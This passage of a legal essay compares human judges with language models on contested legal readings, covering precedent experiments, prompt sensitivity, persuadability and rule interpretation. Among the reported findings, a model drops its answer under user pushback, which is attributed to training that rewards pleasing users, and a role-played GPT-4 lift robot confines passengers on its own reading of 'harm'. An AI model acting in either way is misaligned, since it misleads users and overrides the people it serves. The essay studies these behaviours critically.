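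*Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) gives figures from the European Court of Human Rights. A panel of seven judges, called a Chamber, hears most cases, and a few go on to the seventeen judges of the Grand Chamber. Of 6,093 decisions about the right to a fair trial, the Grand Chamber gave 191. Before 2015, Chambers found a violation in about 87 per cent of the cases in the data and the Grand Chamber in 63 per cent. From 2015 the figures were 70 and 47 per cent. The Grand Chamber's outcomes were thus closer to an even split, as we would expect if doubtful cases are more likely to reach it. But cases may also reach it because they are important, and the later Grand Chamber figure rests on only 34 decisions.

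They also trained a computer model to predict outcomes from the facts. When trained only on Grand Chamber cases, it did no better than chance on ordinary Chamber cases. This is consistent with the highest court's cases being a poor guide to the rest, but the model had only 116 training cases each time, which may be enough to explain the failure.

The selection argument limits what we can infer from Llewellyn's samples, but it does not show that published rules settle all the other disputes. *Legal Realism and ‘Working’ Rules* discusses Schauer's idea that unwritten "working" rules can also make cases easy. If the state's courts always made cafés pay for stolen coats, lawyers would find the next coat case easy even if the published rule were obscure. The article argues that this idea is in tension with another realist claim, that factors outside the law, such as a judge's personality, often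 drive decisions. The more those factors matter, the less lawyers can rely on an unwritten pattern.

Knowing that most disputes are easy also does not help the judges in the gym case decide what to do, because their case is one of the doubtful ones.

### Constraint without a single answer

Even when a doubtful case has no single correct answer, a standard can constrain the judge's choice in at least three ways.

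The law can exclude options. This is clearest in the formal models of precedent, where a decision can settle some combinations of facts and leave others open. In the gym case, the judges may choose the broad or the narrow reading, but they may not hold that Marsh's case had nothing to do with belongings.

A standard can also give judges reasons to rank the options it leaves open. Suppose a third judge proposes to rule for the gym by saying only that every locker case depends on its own facts. Her ground, like the narrow reading, is consistent with all four earlier decisions and lets the gym win. But gyms and their members would learn much less from it about their legal position, so it is the worse way to reach that result. The standard may not rank the narrow reading against the broad one, because the narrow reading fits the earlier decisions better and judges may disagree about which is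 more just.

A standard can limit someone's reasons for a choice even when it leaves the choice open. A hiring committee with two equally good candidates may appoint either, but not because one is the chairman's cousin. Dworkin similarly held that a judge's reason for adopting an approach to precedent must be that she thinks it right in principle, not that she likes the answer it gives in the case before her.

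Llewellyn's texts support all three kinds of constraint, but not equally. He clearly believed in exclusion. Besides the severe limits he described in 1950 and his four illegitimate techniques, he observed in 1930 that lawyers expected "a good paper justification" for any decision, however appealing the facts. He never measured how much these constraints exclude. He also thought that nearly every appeal worth bringing has a good legal argument on each side, so he could not have expected exclusion to decide many of them.

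Llewellyn also thought some correct readings were wiser than others, and he preferred an open change in the law to an unconvincing distinction. But this ranking depends on the sense of the situation, about which good judges disagree. Nothing in his work supports Dworkin's stronger view that one reading is almost always best as a matter of law. Llewellyn listed the belief in a single right answer among the things that steady judges, but he did not share it.

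Llewellyn was most explicit about how judges should choose. His condition about motive constrains a judge even when the precedents permit every available result.

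## Does precedent move judges and language models alike?

Nobody can tell from a published opinion whether the judge would have voted differently under another precedent. Experimenters can learn more by giving many judges the same dispute and varying the precedent at random. Two researchers in Chicago later gave the same disputes to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

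### The general's appeal

In the first of these experiments, 31 US federal judges had up to 55 minutes to decide an appeal to the United Nations tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) adapted the appeal from a real case. A general had supplied an allied force in Bosnia with ammunition, fuel and officers' salaries, although he knew that its soldiers were committing grave crimes against civilians. The trial judges convicted him of aiding and abetting them. On appeal, the two sides agreed on the facts and disputed only whether a person must direct his help specifically towards a crime to be guilty of aiding it. The prosecution conceded that the general had not done so, which meant he would go free if the law required specific direction.

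Each judge received one of two earlier decisions by the tribunal's appeals judges. *Šainović* helped the prosecution because the appeals judges had reviewed the authorities at length and rejected the specific direction requirement. *Vasiljević* helped the general because they had mentioned specific direction while explaining what aiding and abetting means.

Each judge also received one of two defendants. Ante Horvat, a Croat, deeply regretted the bloodshed and had joined a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, led a nationalist party. Neither man's character was relevant to the legal question.

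The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 percentage points. Law professors the researchers surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendants' characters.

The sample was small, with about fifteen judges in each group, so a gap of 45 points amounts to roughly seven votes. If both precedent groups had split about evenly, the margin of error on the difference between them would have been about 35 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent.

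Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries, including the Americans. They had expected *Vasiljević* to be strong enough to sway the American judges. In the other six countries they added a much stronger decision for the defence, a disguised version of the real appeal with exactly the same facts as the general's. The effect of precedent was still barely detectable. They estimated that it was smaller than either the effect of the defendant's character or the effect on sentencing of an arbitrary number of years in the instructions. However, 228 of the judges came from Argentina, Brazil, China, France and Germany, civil law countries where courts cite precedents but generally have no common-law duty to follow them.

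### GPT-4o as an appeals judge

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the American version of the appeal. The precedent strongly affected its decisions and the defendant's character did not, the opposite of the pattern among the judges. They also tried rewording the instructions to make the model behave more like a judge, without success.

Human beings can show the same pattern. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, reported that 91 students at elite American law schools followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. Being a machine therefore does not by itself explain why GPT-4o differs from the judges in this experiment.

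Comparing a model to a panel of judges is difficult because the thirty-one judges differ in training and temperament, whereas running GPT-4o many times is more like asking one person the same question repeatedly. The runs can establish how GPT-4o behaves, but not how another model would.

GPT-4o's training text may also have included the tribunal's decisions or the 2016 study. But if the model had relied on memorized tribunal law, it should have given the same answer whichever precedent it received, so memorization is a poor explanation for the strong effect of precedent. It explains the missing effect of sympathy somewhat better, since it is clear from the 2016 study that the defendant's character is a distraction.

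### When following is a choice

Posner and Saran describe the model as "following the law more accurately than the judges did". Llewellyn would have questioned this, because the judges could get around both precedents by accepted methods, and the lawyers pointed out how in their briefs.

The prosecution argued that the passage from *Vasiljević* was taken out of context, because the judges there had not been trying to define aiding and abetting systematically. The outcome of that case had not depended on the passage either, so on the strict view it was dictum. The defence answered *Šainović* in the same way, citing a dissenting judge who had thought the issue irrelevant to the result. It also pointed out that the accused in *Šainović*, unlike the general, had belonged to the same army as the soldiers he helped and had been at the scene of the crimes.

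The table shows what four readers would decide if each applied an accepted technique consistently.

| How the reader treats the precedent | Decision with *Vasiljević* | Decision with *Šainović* | Measured effect of precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the loose view and applies whatever the earlier judges wrote | Acquit | Convict | As large as possible |
| Takes the strict view of both, and thinks the law should require specific direction | Acquit | Acquit | None |
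| Takes the strict view of both, and thinks it should not | Convict | Convict | None |
| Follows the long discussion in *Šainović*, treats the passage in *Vasiljević* as a dictum, and thinks the law should not require specific direction | Convict | Convict | None |

GPT-4o behaved most like the reader in the top row. All four readers treat cases in orthodox ways, yet three of them would appear unaffected by precedent in the experiment. The judges may therefore have followed the law even if precedent had no visible effect on their decisions. A strong effect also does not show that the model obeyed the law more closely, since following a case that one could properly have distinguished is a choice too.

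The uncertainty in the experiment also existed at the real tribunal, where appeals judges gave opposite answers in different cases. The judges in *Šainović* said that when earlier decisions conflict, they must choose which to follow or depart from both for "cogent reasons", as quoted in IRMCT's *Specific direction*, a digest of the tribunal's decisions.

The researchers used a stronger precedent outside the United States. Its facts were the same as those in the general's case, so a judge could not honestly distinguish it and owed the parties a good reason if she departed from it. The weak effect of precedent in the larger study is therefore better evidence against judges' fidelity to precedent than the American result is, although most of the judges who saw this decision had no duty to follow precedent in their own countries.

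The leeways do not justify the effect of sympathy either, since none of the four readers in the table would treat Horvat and Vuković differently. They do explain how the judges could vote partly on sympathy and still write respectable opinions. A judge who felt for Horvat could call *Šainović* irrelevant on its facts, and a judge who disliked Vuković could call *Vasiljević* a dictum. Both techniques are accepted, but using them for these reasons would violate Llewellyn's condition about motive.

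### A car accident in another state

An answer is easier to score when the law gives more definite instructions. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) registered their analysis plan in advance, then gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. The accident had connections to several American states, so the judges first had to work out which state's law applied.

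Wyoming courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened, a definite instruction that lawyers call a rule. South Dakota courts weigh several connections and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, an open instruction that lawyers call a standard. The researchers told each judge that she sat in one of these two states. In some versions of the case, the accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska, and in others the locations were switched. The researchers also varied which party was more sympathetic. Depending on the version, the law seemed to require either a cap on damages or full compensation.

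The table gives the answer that a straightforward reading would produce, assuming that the South Dakota standard favours the state where both parties live.

| The court sits in | The accident happened in | Both parties live in | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | The state with the cap | The state without it | Capped damages |
| Wyoming | The state without the cap | The state with it | Full damages |
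| South Dakota | The state with the cap | The state without it | Full damages |
| South Dakota | The state without the cap | The state with it | Capped damages |

Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard. They found no effect of sympathy. In a 2021 version of the paper, they added that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. In a summary for a law blog, posted by Lutzi (2023), they reported some bias towards plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard, and said that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to go by the place of the accident.

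Posner and Saran gave the same problem to newer models in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro made no errors in any version of the case, though some other models did. The press reported scores of 100 per cent for GPT-5 and 52 per cent for the judges.

Judges who decided deliberately could still score 52 per cent, close to chance, on a question with two answers. A judge who always awarded full damages would give the expected answer in two of the four rows, as would one who always applied the law of the place of the accident. The researchers saw signs of both habits.

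The score also depends on what counts as an error. Posner and Saran adopted Klerman and Spamann's definition of an error as a departure from the law. They conceded that a departure is not always lawless, since a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it gives her. In Wyoming, the score reasonably tests whether someone obeys a fairly clear rule. In South Dakota, a judge who gave most weight to the place of the accident may have weighed the connections badly or just differently, and either counts as an error.

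GPT-5's perfect score is therefore good evidence that it can find a rule in legal materials and apply it reliably, even when a sympathetic party would lose. It does not show how the model would choose between two readings that competent lawyers accept, because the researchers had marked one answer as correct in advance. If they gave GPT-5 the gym dispute, they could not mark either answer wrong, so they would have to record which reading it chose and test which changes to the facts altered that choice.

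### Do other models behave the same way?

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to such a test by studying cases with no demonstrably correct answer. They collected about 50,000 decisions on short invented disputes in which applying a rule conflicted with doing justice in the particular case. The decisions came from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

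The people tended to balance law and justice, while the models' decisions depended largely on their instructions. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to do justice, they disregarded the rules. They became somewhat less rigid if the instructions mentioned sympathy for the parties or asked them to predict what a judge would decide.

Katz and Zamir also found that precedents had little effect on the models. This weakens the conclusion, drawn from *Judge AI*, that language models follow precedent, particularly since both studies tested GPT-4o. But the results may be compatible. In the general's appeal, the earlier decision was the best evidence of what the law required. When a dispute already comes with a clear rule, a precedent may add little for a model instructed to follow the law. This explanation is only a guess, but being formalist is clearly different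 from following precedent, and "formalist" describes these models better.

Models do not always ignore sympathy. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, for a tendency to see people as more virtuous because someone has wronged them. It found that this tendency was elevated, but that results differed considerably between models and between runs. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had models play jurors in controversial criminal trials. The simulated jurors' decisions varied with their ideology and their affinity with the defendant, and an emotional statement by the defendant could help or hurt him. Jurors mostly judge facts and people, so these findings do not directly contradict the results on points of law, but they do suggest that GPT-4o's indifference to Horvat's remorse depends on the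 task and the role as well as the model.

Researchers can compare models with judges' average behaviour when nobody knows the correct answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) does this for the length of criminal sentences. It reports that every model came closer to the judges' average than the judges themselves did, and that this suggests models can sentence more accurately. But judges and models score well on this measure by being typical. A judge who gave a lighter sentence because of something unusual in the file would score worse, whether or not she was right.

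Most of these newer tests also use short descriptions rather than full briefs. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, reviewed the research on human judges and argued that we are likely to learn much about courts only from fairly realistic experiments with real judges. They also noted that few experiments had tested the effect of law directly, and that those few had found it "puzzlingly weak". The evidence on humans in this comparison therefore comes from a handful of studies.

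### A better judge or a worse one?

The case for the models starts with equality before the law. Horvat and Vuković had done the same things, and the tribunal had to decide whether those things were a crime. If the answer depends on which man showed remorse, the law treats likeable people differently. The experiment also combined remorse with nationality, so part of the 45-point gap may reflect how American judges felt about Serbs and Croats, which would not be a good reason to decide the cases differently.

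Posner doubts that consistency makes the models good judges. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that "the AI was a formalist", pointed out that law students are too, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He and Saran had argued in *Judge AI* that judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because they can depart from a rule when it would produce a bad result.

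The comparison with students is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than Posner's question implies. People object to student judges because students lack experience, know little law and have no record of sound decisions. Treating two defendants alike is not a sign of any of those faults. GPT-4o's resemblance to the students would count against it only if the judges were right to depart from the students' pattern, which is the point in dispute.

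Llewellyn's distinction between the type of situation and the people in it does not favour the judges in the general's appeal. Horvat's remorse is a fireside fact that has no bearing on whether the law should punish commanders who knowingly supply a criminal army, so a judge with good situation sense should have put it aside when she decided what the crime requires.

The judges are easier to defend in the car accident case. Sympathy for the particular parties did not move them, yet many awarded full compensation where the law seemed to cap it. They may have thought that injured people in general should recover their whole loss, which is at least a view about a type of situation. GPT-5 never acted on such a view. But a cap on damages is a deliberate limit on what injured people can recover, and Llewellyn expected judges to accept a legislature's policy while it was still reasonably fresh.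 He would have wanted to know why these judges thought they could set it aside. We cannot tell from the experimental results whether they had a good reason or just overlooked the problem.

Critics of the models also object that a good answer does not prove good reasoning. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that language models can produce persuasive, law-like writing without doing legal interpretation. Posner similarly doubts that a model's stated reasons are what led to its decision. The objection is sound, but it applies to people as well. The judges in the war crimes experiment wrote about precedent and policy, and nothing in their reasons indicated that the defendant's character had affected their decisions.

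Posner thinks the models learned law from the "official story", the formal reasoning in published opinions. If so, GPT-4o may imitate how judges write more closely than how they decide. Opinions cite many precedents but rarely mention that the judge liked one of the parties. A model trained on them would learn to rely on precedents and ignore the parties' characters, whether or not it had anything like a commitment to the law.

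Posner wants a person to decide close cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A defender of the models could answer that consistently following the nearest precedent is better than flipping a coin, because people can plan around it. This works only if the model gives the same reading when a lawyer words the question differently.

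## How steadily do language models read a contested rule?

The member's lawyer could ask a language model whether Marsh's case makes the gym liable for the stolen phone, while the gym's lawyer could ask whether the case leaves the gym free to refuse the claim. A "yes" to one question is a "no" to the other, so a steady model's answers would favor the same side whichever lawyer asked.

Suppose each lawyer asks the model fifty times. If about half of the replies favour the gym and the rest favour the member, the model is inconsistent. If every reply favours the gym, the model is consistent, but its answer is still a choice between two readings that competent lawyers would accept. A model that gives the same answer a hundred times could set out the opposing argument in every reply or in none.

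### Rewording the question

American judges often ask how an ordinary speaker of English would understand a disputed word. In *Snell v United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the word was "landscaping" in an insurance policy. One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked language models the question. He reasoned that they could help predict how people ordinarily use words because they had trained on so much writing, from novels to comment threads.

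In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 138 short insurance disputes. In one, a driver's policy covers car accessories, and an accident damages his GPS unit. They put each dispute to GPT-4 and to fourteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and worded the question in nine ways. Some versions only changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", or listed two options in the opposite order. Others reversed the question, for example by asking whether the driver was *not* covered.

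Small changes of this kind could produce completely different conclusions. The researchers also compared the models' judgments with those of 1,338 American English speakers on the same disputes. They found at best a moderate correlation, which for some models appeared only with certain wordings. They cite Jonathan Choi, who wrote 2,000 paraphrases of each of five disputes and also found the models very sensitive to wording. A lawyer could therefore try a dozen phrasings and show the judge only the one that helped her client.

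Some of this instability does not concern the meaning of the disputed word. Language models are known to have trouble with negation, and even a person might stumble when asked whether she disagrees that the driver is not covered. A model confused by such a question has misread it, and has not necessarily changed how it interprets "accessory". But trouble with negation doesn't explain why answers change when the order of "yes or no" is swapped.

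The researchers also took a model's answer from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as its first word, so it could not reason before answering. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and many newer models reason first. The results are a good argument against asking a model one blunt question and quoting the reply, as some judges have done, but they are weaker evidence of how a current model would handle a full brief.

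### Six models and a hidden clause

Newer models looked much steadier in an experiment on contracts. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a negotiated clause, and asked readers to infer its contents from the rest. In one contract, a booking agency arranged a concert for a musician. The researchers invented a dispute in which he hurt himself and cancelled, and asked whether the agency could still claim its commission. The hidden clause entitled the agency to it unless the concert had failed through the agency's gross negligence.

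Readers chose one of four answers for each of three such contracts. Lay people were right 55 per cent of the time and lawyers nearly 60 per cent. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were right 88 per cent of the time over repeated runs with the answers in random order. Arbel and Hoffman report that the models also agreed with one another more closely than the human readers did.

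They then tested the six models on 119 recent contracts, where accuracy was 87 per cent. All six were right about 87 of the contracts and all six were wrong about five. If each model had erred independently on 13 per cent of the contracts, we would expect all six to be right about roughly 53 and all six to be wrong about practically none. Their agreement therefore comes partly from shared tendencies. On two of the five contracts that all six got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer.

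The models seem to share a preference for the conventional term. They were right 94 per cent of the time when a hidden clause matched usual practice or the law's default rule, but only 60 per cent of the time when it departed from them. These two figures are rough because another model sorted the clauses. Rewriting the three original contracts to favour the opposite party also reduced accuracy to 60 per cent. Still, the models learned something from the particular contract, since a reader who always guessed the conventional term would have scored close to zero on the unconventional clauses.

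This experiment contradicts the one on insurance disputes less directly than it seems to, because the models were newer and had a whole contract to read. Either difference could explain the better results. The contracts also contained a correct answer written by the parties, whereas Marsh's case has no clause about gyms to settle it. If six models all gave the answer that the gym owner need not pay, that might be the better reading, or the models might just share a bias toward the usual one.

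Even here, wording had some effect. In a further test on 145 contracts, the researchers asked whether one party should win and, in a separate session, whether the other should. The two answers were consistent about 85 per cent of the time.

### Arguing before a model

Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that a good judge must be open to lawyers' arguments without simply agreeing with the better advocate. They wanted to know how far language models manage this when the law is in real doubt.

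The researchers used fifteen appeals on which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A dissent shows that competent lawyers had disagreed, so these cases are close to the kind Llewellyn had in mind. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of every case. The researchers then gave twenty AI judges the facts and one argument from each side, written by different models, and had each judge name a winner. The judges were different models, or the same model with more or less time to reason.

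The researchers assigned the advocates to the two sides at random. A judge that ignored the arguments should therefore let each advocate win about half of its cases. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of wins for two advocates over *n* trials, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

The score is 0 if the advocates win equally often, 0.25 if one of them wins three-quarters of the trials, and 0.5 if one always wins. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the stronger advocate won 58 to 70 per cent of the time. When the gap between the advocates was largest, usually with GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, the stronger one won 63 to 91 per cent of the time.

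Some of that is luck, because random results rarely split exactly in half. With about a hundred trials for each pair, a judge that ignored the arguments would still score around 0.04, so the lowest scores are evidence of only a modest effect.

A model can also score low because it is close to guessing. This was apparently true of GPT-5 nano, a small model that had the lowest score of all when it did minimal reasoning. When Suttle and Lillis gave it only the argument against its own earlier answer, it changed sides in 82 per cent of trials.

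A judge can reasonably be swayed by better legal points, and there is some evidence that these models were. An advocate model given a summary of the lawyers' arguments in the real case beat the same model without the summary in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. It is less clear whether the model judges preferred the arguments a lawyer would. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the more persuasive one in only 100. Neither graduate ranked GPT-4o last as an advocate, although the model judges consistently found it the least persuasive.

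The order of the arguments, by contrast, has no legal significance. Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. The reversal changed the winner in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, depending on the judge. The table gives four of the results. Its last column, calculated from the column before it, shows how often two answers from the same judge could differ by chance alone.

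| Judge | Reversing the order changed the winner | Gave its usual answer when it saw no arguments | Two answers could differ by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11% | 92% | Up to 15% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 93% | Up to 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18% | 97% | Up to 6% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 72% | Up to 40% |

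If a model gives its usual answer 92 per cent of the time and the other answer 8 per cent of the time, two separate answers can differ in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15 per cent, of cases. On this comparison, reversing the order clearly affected the answers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 nano, but the changes in Gemini's answers may have been random variation. Suttle and Lillis conclude more broadly that reversing the order had a significant effect, but they compare the first column of figures with how often a single answer differed from the model's usual one, rather than with how often two answers differ from each other. My comparison is also rough, because the repeated answers came from prompts without any arguments.

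The models also had steady preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each favoured one party to a statistically significant degree in 73 to 87 per cent of the fifteen cases when the order of the arguments was varied, although appeal judges had split on every case. The favoured party was the one that had won in court only about half the time or less. A client would find a model that consistently chooses one reading fairly predictable, but its consistency is not evidence that the law required that reading.

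In another test, the researchers asked each model to decide a case without any arguments, then gave it an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger thinking budget reached the opposite result in 11 per cent of trials when the argument came in a fresh prompt, and in 55 per cent when its first answer stayed in the conversation and the argument came as a user's reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7 and 10 per cent of trials respectively. The researchers attribute Claude's behaviour to training that rewards models for pleasing users. A gym member who argued with such a model after it refused her claim might therefore do better than one who put her whole case in her first message.

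### Past decisions as evidence

A company that uses a model to decide claims may show it similar past claims, much as a lawyer hands precedents to a judge. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separately tests how the facts of those past claims and the decisions recorded for them affect the model's decision on a new claim.

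In one example, a customer asks Steam, the online game shop, to refund a game he bought nine days ago and has played for three hours. The seller has since removed a feature it advertised. The policy, as the researchers paraphrase it, guarantees refunds within fourteen days to people who have played for less than two hours, and leaves other requests to the shop's discretion. The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved this request in one of six tries. The researchers then added three past cases in which the customer had a weaker claim, for example after 120 hours of play. When the shop was recorded as denying those three refunds, the model never approved the new one. When the researchers changed only the recorded decisions to approvals, the model approved the new refund every time.

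They repeated this with 65 requests under nine policies based on real ones, including Airbnb's and Apple's. They chose requests that DeepSeek had sometimes approved and sometimes denied. Each request had three past cases whose facts called for approval and three whose facts called for denial, all close copies with a few details changed. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new request. Without past cases, it approved 55 per cent.

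| Recorded decision in the past cases | Past facts call for approval | Past facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44% | 74% |
| None shown | 33% | 59% |
| Denied | 6% | 29% |

Changing the recorded decisions from denials to approvals raised approval of the new request by an average of 42 percentage points. But when no decisions were shown, approval was 26 points lower after past cases that deserved approval than after past cases that deserved denial. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, showed the same pattern, with effects of 33 and 21 points. Recorded decisions also influenced Claude Haiku 5.5, which the researchers tested only on invented policies.

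Much of this table would be familiar to a common-law lawyer. If the shop approved a refund on weaker facts, the new customer has an *a fortiori* argument for his own, and the model approved most often in that cell. If the shop denied a refund on stronger facts, the same argument works against him, and the model almost never approved. When the past decisions suited their facts, neither argument is available, and the results were more mixed. This is roughly the pattern that Horty's result model of precedent requires if the past cases were stronger or weaker than the request on every relevant point. The researchers did not ensure that they were.

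But the model's instructions were to apply the written policy, and nothing in them made past decisions binding. A refund desk that follows three mistaken approvals makes a fourth mistake, though a common-law court bound by those decisions might have had to follow them.

The middle row is harder to defend because a past case with no recorded decision has no authority, yet its facts still changed the result. Yao and colleagues suggest that the model may use the stronger cases to work out what the new request lacks, or that those cases may raise its standard for approval. They asked three people to judge 40 of the requests from the policies alone. The effect was about as large on requests these people would have approved as on those they would have denied, so the model was not just correcting its own mistakes.

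In the gym dispute, this would mean that a member could hurt their own case by citing the victory of an earlier member with much better facts, whose locker stood open beside the front desk.

The recorded decisions had much more effect when the past cases closely resembled the new request. When the past cases were close copies of a different request under the same policy, changing the decisions moved DeepSeek by only 9 points, compared with 43 in the same run when they were close copies of the request itself. Most precedents resemble the new dispute much less than a copy with three details changed does, so the 42-point effect is more relevant to a company that handles thousands of nearly identical claims than to a court reading Marsh's case.

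On the invented policies, letting DeepSeek reason before it answered reduced the effect of the recorded decisions from 55 to 38 points. When the model had no past cases, reasoning also reduced the share of borderline requests it approved from 54 to 25 per cent, even though the policy wording was the same.

### Telling a model how to interpret

If models disagree about what a rule means, their developers could rewrite the rule or tell the models how to interpret it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches. The researchers took 56 rules for good answers from the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic published for its Claude models. They asked five open-weight models whether the replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

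They measured disagreement with Shannon entropy. For one rule and one conversation, let *P*(*y*) be the share of interpreters who give the judgment *y*, which here is "complies" or "does not comply". The entropy is

*D* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*).

*D* is 0 if all five models agree, about 0.72 if they split four to one, and about 0.97 if they split three to two. It reaches its maximum of 1 with an even split, which requires an even number of interpreters.

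For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. One of the highest rates of disagreement, more than 85 per cent, was for a rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". It is hard to judge whether a reply about spreadsheet formulas, for example, meets that requirement.

Entropy measures disagreement among the chosen interpreters, which may be less than the disagreement among lawyers. All five models tended to read rules broadly when they weren't told how to read them. If they all read a rule broadly, its entropy would be zero, even if lawyers could equally well read it narrowly.

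For the five rules that divided the models most, the researchers added one of twelve interpretive instructions. One told the models to read narrowly, as a textualist would, another to read broadly in light of the rule's purpose, and the other ten came from more specific canons. Disagreement was usually at or near its highest when the models had no instruction, but the best instruction varied by rule. Many instructions reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, while only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

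Limiting interpreters to fewer methods can increase entropy, although He and colleagues argue that it cannot because there are fewer methods to choose from. Suppose nine of twelve methods make the gym pay and three do not, giving an entropy of 0.81. If a court then permits only six methods, three from each side, the entropy rises to 1. Whether a restriction reduces entropy depends on which methods it removes. He and colleagues do acknowledge that some instructions failed to reduce disagreement in practice.

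To improve the rules, the researchers used one model to propose new wordings and another to judge conversations under each of the twelve instructions. They kept the wordings that produced the least disagreement. The table gives three of the five rules in shortened form, with their average entropy over 5,000 conversations that they had not used to write the revisions.

| Original rule for a reply | Entropy | Revised rule | Entropy |
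|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | 0.345 | Do not infringe them | 0.096 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |

These are large improvements in consistency, but the first revision also changes what the rule requires. A reply with a pancake recipe does not promote torture, so it plainly satisfies the revised rule. It doesn't discourage torture either, so an interpreter applying the original rule has to decide whether silence is enough. The revision removes this disagreement by no longer requiring active opposition. (One passage in the paper swaps the two versions, but they differ in meaning whichever came first.) Most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions did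 not think their meaning had changed substantially.

The same method would work on Marsh's case. If someone rewrote the rule to match the narrow reading, almost every model would agree that the gym owes nothing, but the member would lose because of the new wording. He et al. accept that a rule that is read consistently may no longer do what its makers intended, and that people sometimes have good reasons to leave a rule ambiguous.

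### Answers that leave out the other reading

A model can also settle a doubtful question without telling anyone that it was doubtful, which some researchers call ambiguity collapse. In a conversation that He and colleagues describe, GPT-4 played a robot running a lift. It had to obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Passengers told it that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple who seemed unaware of this asked for the lobby, the robot locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It later released them, reasoning that keeping them there was now likely to do more harm than good.

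The word "harm" could have covered confinement from the beginning. The model first gave more weight to the risk of infection and later to the effects of being shut in a lift, although the law had not changed. The couple in the lift would not have known that the rule had another reasonable reading under which they could get out.

Most of the experiments above cannot measure how often models omit a reading this way, because the researchers asked for a single answer. Suttle and Lillis told their judges to put only the winner's name on the last line. Yao and colleagues asked for a decision and one sentence of reasons. In the insurance study, people could answer "can't decide", but the models had to choose between yes and no. These formats make the results easy to count. A fair test of omission would let the model answer the gym question freely and then check whether it had explained both the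 broad and narrow readings of Marsh's case.

One possible remedy is to report how strongly a model favours each reading. Arbel and Hoffman imagine a party telling a court that a model gives one version of a missing clause a probability of 87 per cent and another 11 per cent. The court would at least learn of the alternative. But the figures would describe the model's prediction, not the share of lawyers who accept each reading. Purushothama and colleagues also found that the probabilities behind their models' answers did not reliably indicate what people thought.

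Omitting a reading does the most damage when the model is consistent. If the gym owner gets two different answers from an inconsistent model, he may realize that he needs a lawyer. But if he asks a consistent model fifty times and every answer is that he owes nothing, with no mention of the broad reading, he will only become more confident. Asking other companies' models may not help much either, since different models can favor the same conventional answer.

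## What would constrain an AI agent that must choose a reading?

When a language model answers a lawyer's question, somebody else still has to act on the answer, but an AI agent may act on its own reading immediately. If the gym's agent reads Marsh's case narrowly, it refuses the member's claim and moves on to the next claim, and nobody may ever learn that the case had two possible readings.

### Agents that obey the law

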